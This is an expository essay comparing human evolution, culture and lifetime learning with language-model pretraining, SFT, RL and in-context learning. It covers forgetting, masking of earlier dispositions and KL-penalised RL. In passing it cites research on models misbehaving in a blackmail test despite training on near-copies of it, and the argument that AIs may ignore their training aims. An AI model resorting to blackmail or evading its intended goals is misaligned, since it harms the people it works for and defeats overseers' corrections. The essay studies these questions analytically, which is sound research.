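Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, compares evolution to a search over architectures, training settings and reward functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. To show how this differs from pretraining, he describes two twelve-layer networks. One is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, and the other connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. They will do different things after training on the same data, so the choice of architecture builds in a strong bias. But that choice isn't pretraining, because neither network has learned anything when training begins.

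If evolution corresponds to the design of the learner, pretraining most naturally corresponds to culture, since people wrote almost all of the training text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as a technology that lets people use information that others have accumulated.

This supports the matching less than it appears to. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes between people, as writing and printing did. He regards language models as a form of information retrieval more than as minds. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the same work, compares them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. A library can hold a hundred books in favour of table manners and ten against without having any disposition to be polite. Calling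 a model a cultural learner therefore requires the further claim that it acquires dispositions from the text. The experiments by Tice and colleagues give this claim some support, because documents about well-behaved AIs changed which actions their models chose.

An answer in CuriousApe11's online discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* gives a slightly different mapping. Evolution adjusts the learner's settings, cultural evolution adjusts the process that produces the training data, and learning works on the data that arrive. On this mapping, culture led people to write the text and developers to select it, and pretraining is the learning that follows. A conflict between genes and culture would then correspond to a conflict between the network's design and the choice of its data, not between two stages of training.

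SFT is also hard to match to a human channel because, like pretraining, it trains the model by imitation. If imitating what others write is cultural learning, both stages are cultural. A conflict between them would be more like one between the customs of a person's childhood and those of her first workplace.

### Training as one lifetime

Quintin Pope holds that all training by gradient descent, from pretraining to RL, resembles the learning one person does during her life. Gradient descent, the standard learning rule, changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error. People learn throughout life from errors in predicting what they will see or hear, and from rewards. Models likewise learn from prediction errors in pretraining and from rewards in RL.

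Pope also argues that human lives are better evidence than human evolution. Billions of people have formed values under slightly different conditions, and researchers can observe them and even run experiments. The human species evolved once, under conditions that nobody can now measure well. In considering how an AI's values relate to its training, he once gave human learning about 60% of the weight, human evolution about 4%, and all other evidence, including machine learning results, the rest. He later said that he had moved much of the weight to machine learning results, which also makes human lifetimes, the basis of his own analogy, less important.

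### Direct and indirect optimisation

Pope's main argument is about what each process changes. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the error on the current examples, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The parameters hold what the model has learned, so each step alters its knowledge and habits directly.

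Evolution has no such access to a brain. A genome $g$ sets up a way of learning, and the learning then depends on the surroundings $E$ in which a person grows up:

$$\theta_{\text{brain}} = \text{Learn}(g, E)$$

Selection acts only on the genome $g$, according to how many offspring its carriers leave. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. Evolution then takes one small step, and everything that brain learned is lost except what other people picked up from it. Evolution could make sugar pleasant to humans, but a child learns to love carrot cake by eating it. In AI training, a single gradient step on a review that praises carrot cake raises the probability of that review's exact words.

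It follows that once we know $g$ and $E$, we learn nothing more about what a person values from knowing what evolution selected for. Pope uses this point to dispute the argument that because people do not care about genetic fitness, AIs will ignore the aims of their training. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection could not favor those who valued it more. A training process that acts directly on an AI's parameters does not face this obstacle.

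The argument also counts against treating pretraining as evolution. Pretraining and SFT both change $\theta$, while genes set up the process by which culture and experience change a brain. A conflict between pretraining and SFT is therefore a conflict between earlier and later learning, and the relevant human cases are those in which a person learned one thing and later learned something that conflicted with it.

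One reply appeals to mathematics. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in evolutionary biology, treats the two processes as analogous and credits Oly Sourbut with conditions under which they are equivalent. A short calculation shows why such an equivalence is plausible. Suppose that each child has the genome $g + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small mutation, equally likely in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each gene. If the number of offspring is proportional to fitness $F$, the average mutation in the next generation, with each child counted by its offspring, is

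$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta\,F(g+\delta)]}{\mathbb{E}[F(g+\delta)]} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{\nabla F(g)}{F(g)}$$

The population therefore moves in the direction that increases fitness fastest, even though each mutation is undirected. This requires a fixed fitness function and genes that vary continuously, but real environments change and DNA is discrete. Critics add that the random variation in gradient training has a different form and that its step sizes follow a different rule. Even an exact equivalence would not refute Pope's point, because the gradient in this formula is taken over genomes, so it describes how selection changes them and not how a genome produces a brain.

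A second reply is that gradient descent may be less direct than it seems. Developers choose the examples and the scores, but not the resulting disposition. For example, when Kutasov and colleagues trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, the training did not stop misbehaviour elsewhere. In RLHF, the reward model adds another layer between the developers and the chatbot, much as inherited reward circuits stand between evolution and a person's learning.

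Sourbut argues that analogies of this kind are loose but not baseless. Pope would ask whether the mechanism behind a human result is also present in training. These positions are compatible, because a loose analogy can suggest what to look for, but only an experiment or a shared mechanism can show that the suggestion was right.

### Training as evolution

*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), by the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, describes all of training as very fast evolution. Random starting parameters supply the variation, human text is the environment, and the need to predict it is the selection pressure. RLHF adds a second layer of selection, which they compare to sexual selection. They also cite an estimate, obtained from ChatGPT, that one person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text.

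This fits poorly with their own definition of evolution, which requires blind variation and selection over a population. Gradient descent usually works on one model and calculates which way to move it. They also call the architecture a "digital genome", because it limits what the model can learn without determining it. That puts the genes where Byrnes puts them, and makes training seem like something that happens to an organism with those genes.

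The prompt fits the matching better. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, but it can still adapt to examples and instructions in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel compared this to human learning, which evolution made possible but which works differently from evolution. Karpathy agreed only in part, because in-context learning may itself run something like gradient descent inside the network.

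Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested the comparison experimentally in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They treated a model's weights, which are its parameters, as the genes and in-context learning as plasticity. Biologists call an organism plastic if the same genes can produce different traits in response to a cue. For example, some water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from predators, while genetically identical fleas in safe water do not. Theory predicts that evolution favours plasticity when the environment keeps changing and the cues are reliable, and fixed traits when the environment is stable.

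In one of their tasks, small models saw handwritten characters of 1,623 kinds, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labelled characters and then asked about a new drawing of one of them. The model could copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training. The researchers varied how often the hidden labels changed during training, and how often the labels in the prompt were correct. They then tested the models on prompts whose labels were independent of those currently used in training, and scored their preference as

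$$S = \frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{prompt}} + E_{\text{weights}}}$$

where $E_{\text{prompt}}$ is the model's error if the prompt's label counts as correct and $E_{\text{weights}}$ is its error if the label from training does. A model with errors of 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.8, so it relies mainly on the prompt.

The results largely followed the theory. The models relied on the prompt when labels changed often and prompts were reliable, and on their weights when labels hardly changed. A second task, in which models had to continue a wave from ten noisy points, gave the same general pattern. However, when the labels in the prompt were always right, the models kept using them even if the labels never changed. Biologists would expect flexibility to disappear under such stable conditions because maintaining it uses resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a model may need almost no extra resources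 to stay flexible, or that learning to memorise the labels may be too hard.

With fixed labels, the models first copied from the prompt and later relied more on their weights, but on the wave task at medium stability they relied on their weights first and learned to use the prompt later. The researchers attribute this difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. The models had only four layers and were trained on artificial tasks, with no separate pretraining or post-training, so the study supports the comparison only for conflicts between training and prompt.

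### What one human result predicts

Custom overrode an inherited aversion in the villagers who enjoy chili. To use this case to make a prediction about AI, we can imagine that pretraining has disposed a model to give long answers and a later influence favours short ones. That influence may come from SFT examples, RL scores or an instruction in the prompt.

If pretraining stands for genes and SFT for culture, the villagers' case predicts that SFT will prevail and the answers will become short. But people still feel the burn, which suggests that the model might still give a fairly high probability to continuing past the point where it now stops. The case makes no prediction about RL because it did not set personal learning against genes. Hammond's two-part version counts RL as part of culture, so it predicts short answers whether they come from SFT or from RL.

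If pretraining corresponds to culture, the prediction depends on what innate drives correspond to. If they correspond only to the architecture, the prediction is that text can overcome a bias in the network, such as a tendency to learn simple patterns first. That leaves open whether the model's answers will be long or short. But Byrnes says reward functions also resemble the work of evolution. A drive then corresponds to the scores in RL, and the case predicts that pretraining will prevail over them, so answers will stay long even though short ones score higher. Hammond's prediction for the same model is the opposite. The pairing of drives with scores is imperfect, since innate circuits stay active through life while the scoring ends with training.

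If all training corresponds to one lifetime, no stage corresponds to genes, so a conflict between genes and culture has no counterpart among the stages. Pope, however, compares human reward circuits with a model's reward function, and anyone who uses that pairing to represent drives gets the same prediction as from Byrnes. If all training corresponds to evolution, the counterpart of custom has to be in the prompt. The villagers' case then predicts that an instruction to be brief will prevail over what the model learned at any stage of training.

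| Reading of the analogy | SFT favours short answers | RL favours short answers | Prompt asks for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution, three parts | Short | No prediction | No prediction |
| Pretraining as evolution, two parts | Short | Short | No prediction |
| Pretraining as culture, drives in the architecture | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Pretraining as culture, drives in the reward function | No prediction | Long | No prediction |
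| Training as one lifetime, no counterpart to drives | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Training as evolution | No prediction | No prediction | Short |

A different human case would change the entries. In Taiwan's minor marriages, an aversion kept lowering fertility despite custom. On the three-part reading, this case suggests that the habit of long answers will survive SFT in some form. If drives correspond to the reward function, it suggests instead that RL will keep some influence over a model whose pretraining opposes it. Anyone free to choose both the case and the matching can therefore support almost any forecast about pretraining and RL, so it is important to justify the matching before looking at its predictions.

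### Choosing a matching without looking at the answer

Training stages could be matched to human channels by several features that don't depend on which stage prevails. If the match is based on what a process changes, genes correspond to the architecture and learning rule, since all of these shape the learner. This favours Byrnes and Pope's view. If it is based on where the information comes from, pretraining and most SFT are cultural, while RL on arithmetic problems that a program can check resembles learning from one's own experience. RLHF falls between the two, much as praise from parents does.

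Pretraining could correspond to either genes or culture if stages are matched by order, because evolution comes first, but a child also hears her parents' language before she has learned much from reward. Matching by what is shared instead supports treating all training as evolution, because many conversations use the same weights and leave them unchanged, much as many animals can carry the same genes and pass on nothing they learned.

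Some leading developers doubt that any stage has an exact counterpart. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says he does not think pretraining has a human analogue. He sees similarities to both childhood and evolution, but also large differences. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is pretrained on and knows much less, yet seems to know it more deeply. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that pretraining and RL both lie somewhere between evolution and human learning on the spot, and that in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning. If he is right, a conflict between pretraining and RL does not correspond to a conflict between two human channels.

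Researchers should choose among these grounds by finding what caused the human result, which for chili might be repetition or reinterpretation. They could settle this with human subjects before looking at any model, so that their choice would not depend on the forecast they hoped for.

A matching can also gain support by predicting results that weren't used to choose it. Ku and colleagues did this when they took a rule about changing environments from biology and tested it on networks. Their prediction about perfectly reliable prompts failed, which counts in favour of the method because it shows that the results could have gone against them. None of the works discussed here tests the other matchings in a comparable way.

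The best-supported match is between evolution and the design of the learner, because it rests on what genes do and how little information they can hold. But this match takes genes out of the sequence of training stages, so cases where culture overrides genes no longer predict which stage will prevail, unless RL scores can stand for drives. Matching evolution with pretraining does give clear predictions about the stages, but that match rests mainly on their order and on the broad similarity that both provide a starting point.

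## Differences in storage and timescale

The argument from people to models also requires that the cause of the human pattern be present in training. Two possible causes are where an influence is stored and when it acts, and people and models differ in both.

### Separate stores and shared weights

Forty years of politely leaving the last slice of cake changes connections in a guest's brain but not the DNA she inherited and passes to her children. The innate circuits that genes build also stay active, so sugar still tastes good to someone who has given it up.

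Culture and personal learning are both stored in the brain. Waring and Wood's *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, locates cultural memory in patterns of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. What a person learns from her own rewards also changes synapses. Separate storage therefore protects only what genes contribute.

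Every stage of a language model's training normally changes the same weights, and the pretraining signal usually stops when post-training begins. The finished model has no equivalent of a genome that later learning can't change.

One might expect later training to erase what earlier training left, because it changes the same numbers. But one might equally expect the earlier disposition to survive, because a small change to the weights is often enough to produce the new behaviour. A toy model shows that both can happen. Suppose that a model's tendency to criticise a budget plan is $w_1$, and its tendency to criticise a wedding speech is $w_1 + w_2$. Here $w_1$ is general frankness and $w_2$ is an adjustment for speeches, and a negative total means praise. Pretraining leaves $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$. Later training on speeches alone then pushes the total for speeches down to $-1$. Both weights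 affect that total equally, so gradient descent changes them equally:

$$w_1 = 0.5, \qquad w_2 = -1.5$$

General frankness has fallen by three quarters, although nobody trained the model on budgets. Now suppose that the later training also holds the answers on budgets fixed. The result is

$$w_1 = 2, \qquad w_2 = -3$$

This model praises speeches exactly as much as the other one, but it has kept its earlier frankness and learned an exception for speeches. If a researcher sets $w_2$ to zero, the old behaviour returns in full. The later training mostly erased the earlier disposition in the other model and only masked it in this one, and nobody could tell the two models apart from their answers on speeches.

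### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, since at least 1989 (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026). In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model of two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

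Replay prevents this by mixing old data into the new training. The quantity that training reduces becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old data count. Marek and colleagues did not store any old examples. Before each new task they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the tasks it already knew. With these examples in the mix, the forgetting disappeared.

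Replay works only if the model has enough capacity to retain what it learned earlier while learning something new. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had almost no spare capacity, so it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers sometimes train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run, and further training is more likely to erase earlier learning in these models.

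The evidence on whether larger models forget more is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites an earlier result that forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, but they compared models that predicted their pretraining text equally well. A larger model reaches that level with less training and so has more capacity left.

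Developers also use replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mix that included some of its original post-training data and new examples that the unmodified model had generated. Old data can even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports Kotha and Liang's finding that replaying general pretraining text made learning from new data up to about twice as efficient.

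Training in an earlier stage can also help protect an ability from later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models trained with different recipes can perform equally well at the end of one stage but differ substantially after further training. Including some post-training data in pretraining helped an ability survive, and this benefit was largely additive with that of replay. The experiments did not cover preference optimisation or RL, but they show that a test at the end of a stage is a poor guide to whether an ability will last.

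### Whether replay or a KL penalty acts like a drive

Replay keeps an earlier signal going during a later stage of training, so it resembles a lifelong drive only until training ends. A guest's liking for sugar acts whenever she sees cake, even long after her parents stopped teaching her manners, whereas no pretraining signal is present when a user asks a trained model about a wedding speech.

Replay also tends to preserve old behaviour on old data rather than counteract new behaviour where the two conflict. In the toy model, even when budget plans are replayed, the later training alone determines the speeches. Similarly, a family can have one set of rules for parties and another for home. An innate liking for sugar, by contrast, affects the same choice that manners are supposed to govern.

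The KL penalty in RL is closer to a drive in this respect, because it applies to the same requests for which the model earns rewards. But it usually penalizes divergence from the model as it was after SFT, so it protects habits learned in SFT as much as those learned in pretraining. It also penalizes change in every direction, whereas hunger promotes eating in particular and fades after a meal.

A model can keep its old abilities without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, sometimes with SFT and sometimes with RL. They used no KL penalty, yet when the two methods did equally well on the new task, the RL models kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests. The researchers attribute this to the source of the examples. RL mostly shifts probability among answers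 the model was already fairly likely to give, while SFT examples can be far from anything it would have written.

Old responses and abilities appear to persist for different reasons in humans and in models. Chili still burns after decades of enjoyment because the nerves that detect the burn still work, whereas a model's old ability survives RL because the training never moved the model far from it. A result that depends on a lasting opposing signal, such as the return of the pig's rooting, therefore gives little reason to expect the same in a model. A developer's instruction at the start of every conversation would be a closer counterpart to a drive, since it is present whenever the model acts, but it is not a stage of training.

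### Masking or erasure

Researchers can look inside a model to see what fine-tuning did to it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then to count the letter *b*. In some versions of the new training, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. When the researchers had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons, which they called a wrapper, restored much of the old ability to count *a*.

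Another of their experiments compares models that had a disposition with one that never had it, which tests suppression better than rebound alone does. The researchers first trained models to write short stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists, and finally trained them to write twists again. At the start of this last phase, two of these models and a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists all wrote twists in 12% of their stories.

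| Steps of reverse training | Two models that had once learned twists | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The faster recovery suggests that fine-tuning had masked the disposition in these two models. Four other fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31–69% of stories before the reverse training began, so fine-tuning had not fully suppressed even their visible behavior. All the models were small, and most of the experiments tested abilities rather than dispositions. A model can keep the ability to write harsh criticism without being inclined to write any.

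Work on larger models also suggests that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned in different ways from the same 13-billion-parameter base model. The internal units that mattered for a given language overlapped far more between the three than chance would predict. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common view that SFT mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. In support, it cites evidence that about a thousand examples can be enough and that SFT mostly changes words that carry style.

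Marek and colleagues noticed a clear case of base-model behaviour surviving post-training. When they gave a post-trained Llama model only the marker that opens a text, it began to write the title of a report on a medical trial, an essay about Cinderella and a computer program, much as a base model would. However, training a model to answer well in chats does not penalise it for continuing documents elsewhere. The two dispositions do not conflict, so this case shows less about conflicts than it might seem to.

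Two papers question whether a clean wrapper is possible in shared weights. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that no set of weights contains one ability without also affecting general features. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) argues that changes to shared weights cannot be exactly undone. It proposes freezing the base model and storing later learning in a separate part that developers can remove. Such a model would have something like a genome, because removing the added part would restore the original behaviour exactly. The argument does not contradict Jain and colleagues, because a disposition can be quick to revive even if the revived version differs slightly from the original.

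### How few weights RL changes

If RL changed only a small part of a model, the rest might still hold the earlier dispositions. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged after RL or preference optimisation, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. A KL penalty made little difference. The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network, so they did not form a compact wrapper that someone could remove.

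Part of this stability comes from rounding, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains. Models often run on weights in a format that loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change that registers is about 0.00008. A typical RL step is about 0.000003, so it takes roughly 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although training computed a change for about 99% of them. They looked at single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of training, so rounding may explain less of the earlier result.

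Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer another explanation. They show that

$$|g_i| \le s\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the average push that training gives to weight $i$, $s$ is the strength of the training signal and $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to that weight. Many weights have little effect on which of the likely next words the model chooses, so training hardly pushes on them. The researchers picked out the most sensitive 0.1% of the weights in a small model before training and let RL change only those. The model still made 85% of the improvement in mathematics that it made when RL could change everything.

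A small number of changed weights can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the changes reliably predicted how much a model forgot. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. When they chose SFT examples that kept this distance as small as possible in a simple image task, the model forgot even less than it did with RL. How much of an earlier disposition survives seems to depend more on the answers that training teaches than on whether the stage uses SFT or RL.

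These studies suggest that later training often masks earlier abilities without erasing them, but not always. Earlier abilities tend to survive when later training is narrow, stays close to the model's existing answers or includes old data. A model with little spare capacity has to overwrite some of what it learned before. A person's genome, by contrast, stays the same no matter what she learns or for how long. The lasting trace of an innate drive in a person is therefore weak evidence that pretraining will leave a lasting trace in a model.

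### Acting together and acting in turn

Genes, culture and experience all influence the guest when she sees the cake, whereas training stages run one after another. RL can change what SFT left in the weights, but SFT cannot then change what RL did unless developers run it again. The latest stage therefore has an advantage that none of the three human influences has in the same form, although replaying data from earlier stages reduces it.

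Human channels also affect one another over generations. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated one form of this feedback. Each network inherited its starting weights, learned a task and had a better chance of reproducing if it performed well. Its offspring received the weights it had started with, plus small random changes, and nothing it had learned. After 4,000 generations the networks were no better at the task before training, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to learn it, compared with 1,597 for networks without this history. Editors at the journal eLife rated the evidence incomplete.

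In that simulation, learning shaped what later generations inherited, even though what individuals learned was not itself inherited. Nothing comparable happens within the training of a single language model, because pretraining ends before anyone sees how well RL goes. Developers can use the results to choose a different training recipe for their next model, so similar feedback could occur across generations of models.

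### Simulations with two stores

*Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Marriott and Chebib, 2016) simulates a population in which culture can come to hinder reproduction. Agents move between food sites, gather food and spend energy on breeding and learning. Each agent has a genome, which stays fixed for life, and a set of one-day plans, which at birth are copies of parts of the genome. Each day the agent follows the plan expected to yield the most food for the least energy. Agents that meet during social learning swap slightly altered copies of the plans they used that day.

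The genomes came to allocate more energy to breeding, while the plans that spread between agents allocated less, because breeding takes energy and doesn't help a plan spread. About 36% of the agents that learned from one another had children, compared with about 54% in the groups without social learning. In 21 of 100 runs, the population died out. Young agents bred more than old ones because their plans were still close to their genomes.

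Marriott and Chebib believe that genes and culture can diverge like this only if genetic and cultural information are stored separately and culture passes between individuals who are not parent and child. Their experiment supports the second condition, because the effect appeared only in the group with social learning. It does not test the first, since every group had both a genome and a separate set of plans. Some of the result also follows from the rule for choosing plans, which rewarded saving energy but not having children.

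The companion paper, *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence* (2016), describes a design with a single store, in which learning changes the genome itself and offspring inherit the changed version. This is the closest of its designs to a language model, where each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage left. If Marriott and Chebib are right, their mechanism cannot operate inside one network. SFT and RL can push the same weights in opposite directions, but the network cannot keep a separate version of the weights for each and let the two drift apart over many generations.

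Developers usually keep a copy of the base model, which later training does not change, and can make many chatbots from it. If those chatbots also learned from each other's text, this population of models would have both separate stores and exchange between peers, but a conflict still might not follow. Guttenberg and Rosa (2021), in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, simulated neural networks that evolved while exchanging short messages. Some messages spread and persisted without helping or harming the networks' ability to learn a walking task, possibly because the part of each network that handled messages was only weakly connected to the part that controlled walking.

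A difference in speed can cause problems even when interests do not conflict. Guttenberg and Rosa describe an earlier simulation in which culture changed ten times as fast as genes. When the two depended on each other strongly enough, the genes could not stay adapted because their conditions kept changing. During post-training, no separate process adapts the base model's weights to the changes being made, so this mechanism too could apply only across successive models.

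### Whether culture is displacing genes

Waring and Wood propose that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main system of human inheritance. Their argument depends on speed. They write the rate at which a trait changes as

$$\Delta Z = \frac{h^2 S}{G}$$

where $h^2$ is the share of variation in the trait that people inherit, $S$ is the strength of selection and $G$ is the time between generations. For genes, $G$ is the time from a parent's birth to a child's. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be very short. If $h^2 = 0.5$ and $S = 2$ in both systems, a genetic generation of 20 years gives a change of 0.05 units per year. A cultural generation of six months gives 2 units per year, which is 40 times as fast.

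Culture's advantage builds up over many rounds of copying and selection, whereas a model usually goes through its training stages once, so this advantage doesn't imply that faster, later training will displace pretraining. Waring and Wood also measure the transition by how much of the variation between people each system explains. If culture explained 30% of the variation in a trait and genes explained 20%, culture's share of the two would be 60%. That would not mean that culture prevails in 60% of conflicts with genes, or in any particular person.

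### Text written by earlier models

Text may create feedback between generations of language models, because people publish chatbots' writing online and later models may learn from it in pretraining. A habit that one model learned through RL could then become part of another's base model. There is some evidence that text can carry the effects of RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers from an RL-trained model, it matched the RL model in what it learned and what it forgot. But they chose those answers deliberately, whereas a pretraining corpus would mix them with a great deal of human writing.

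A simple calculation shows how much the mixture matters. Suppose that human writers praise dull speeches 20% of the time, and that a base model praises them as often as its training text does. Post-training then moves the model halfway from that rate to 100%. If a share $m$ of the relevant text in the next corpus comes from the previous chatbot, the next base model's rate of praise is

$$b_{\text{next}} = (1-m)\times 0.2 + m \times \frac{1+b}{2}$$

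where $b$ is the previous base model's rate. With $m = 0.1$, the rate rises from 20% to 24% in one generation and then hardly moves. With $m = 0.5$, it rises to 40%, then 45%, and settles at about 47%. These numbers are invented, and developers could also filter the text.

If pretraining corresponds to genes, this feedback has no close human counterpart, because it puts learned habits directly into the next generation's starting point. If pretraining corresponds to culture, the feedback resembles the way children grow up among customs that their parents' generation has changed, and learn them as if they had always been there. Likewise, a habit that RL first established against the influence of pretraining could be favoured by both stages in a later model. Someone who tested only the later model would find no conflict, and might wrongly attribute the habit to human writers.

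## How training intensity changes the outcome

How much of an earlier disposition can survive depends on how the model stores what it learns and on how intensively developers train it at each stage. The dose of a training signal is its amount and strength, which depend on the number of examples, the size of the reward differences and the number of updates. If pretraining prevails over RL at a small dose of RL but not at a large one, no pattern found in humans can establish in general which of them prevails. For RL with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the dose at which the outcome changes.

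### Starting odds and reward differences

Suppose that a model can either praise a dull wedding speech or criticise it. Before RL it praises the speech with probability $p_0$. Praise earns the reward $r_1$ and criticism earns $r_2$. If $p$ is the probability of praise after training, RL with a penalty of weight $\beta$ tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2 - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

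The first two terms are the average reward, and the bracket is the KL distance from the starting model. At the best value of $p$, a tiny change in $p$ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

$$r_1 - r_2 - \beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right] = 0$$

With $b$ standing for $1/\beta$, this becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

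The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of praise, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. The new log-odds therefore equal the old log-odds plus $b$ times the reward difference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for any number of answers, where each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{br}$.

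A model that praises dull speeches 1% of the time starts with log-odds of about −4.6. A weighted reward difference $b(r_1 - r_2)$ of 2 raises the probability of praise to about 7%. A difference of 4.6 raises it to 50%, and a difference of 9.2 raises it to 99%. The table shows two other starting points as well.

| Weighted reward difference | Starting at 30% | Starting at 1% | Starting at one in a million |
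|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 4.6 | 98% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 9.2 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1% |
| 13.8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

An act that starts with odds ten times lower than another's needs 2.3 more units of weighted reward to become equally likely. The influence of the earlier stages can therefore be measured in the same units as the influence of RL, and the larger of the two determines what the model usually does.

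The effect of a reward depends on its size relative to the penalty weight. If praise earns one point more than criticism, our model praises 7% of dull speeches with a penalty weight of 0.5, about half with a weight of 0.22, and about 99% with a weight of 0.11. Somebody who tested the model at 0.5 would report that the earlier stages had prevailed, while somebody who tested it at 0.11 would report that RL had, even though the judges, their preferences and the speeches were the same.

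### Rare acts and RL without a penalty

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training may never get there. One reason is that RL rewards only the answers a model produces. Over 100,000 answers, an act with a 1% probability will appear about 1,000 times, often enough for training to reinforce it. An act with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 90% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, even a huge reward for it has no direct effect, although rewarding similar acts could still make it more likely. Developers who want such an act can first teach it with SFT examples, which don't have to come from the model.

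Some recent RL methods drop the KL penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $b$ grows without limit, and the formula gives nearly all the probability to the answer with the higher score, however rare it was. But RL without a penalty does not necessarily wipe out everything the model learned earlier, as Shenfeld and colleagues showed in experiments that used no penalty.

### Why RL stays near its starting model

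Shenfeld and colleagues use the name "RL's Razor" for the idea that, of the many ways to do well on a new task, RL tends to reach one close to the original model. They prove a version of this for a simplified setting in which each answer earns either 1 or 0. Under certain mathematical conditions, RL converges to the distribution with the smallest KL distance from the starting model among those that always earn 1.

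Suppose that a model criticises a dull speech 60% of the time, praises it mildly 30% of the time and praises it lavishly 10% of the time. Any praise earns 1 and criticism earns 0, so a model that always gave praise would have a perfect score, whether the praise was mild, lavish or a mix. The perfect scorer with the smallest KL distance from the starting model keeps the original ratio of mild to lavish praise, giving mild praise 75% of the time and lavish praise 25%. Its distance is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92, compared with $\log 10$, or about 2.30, for a model that gives only lavish praise. SFT on lavish compliments would push the model towards the more distant solution.

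RL stays close because it trains on the model's own answers, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation.

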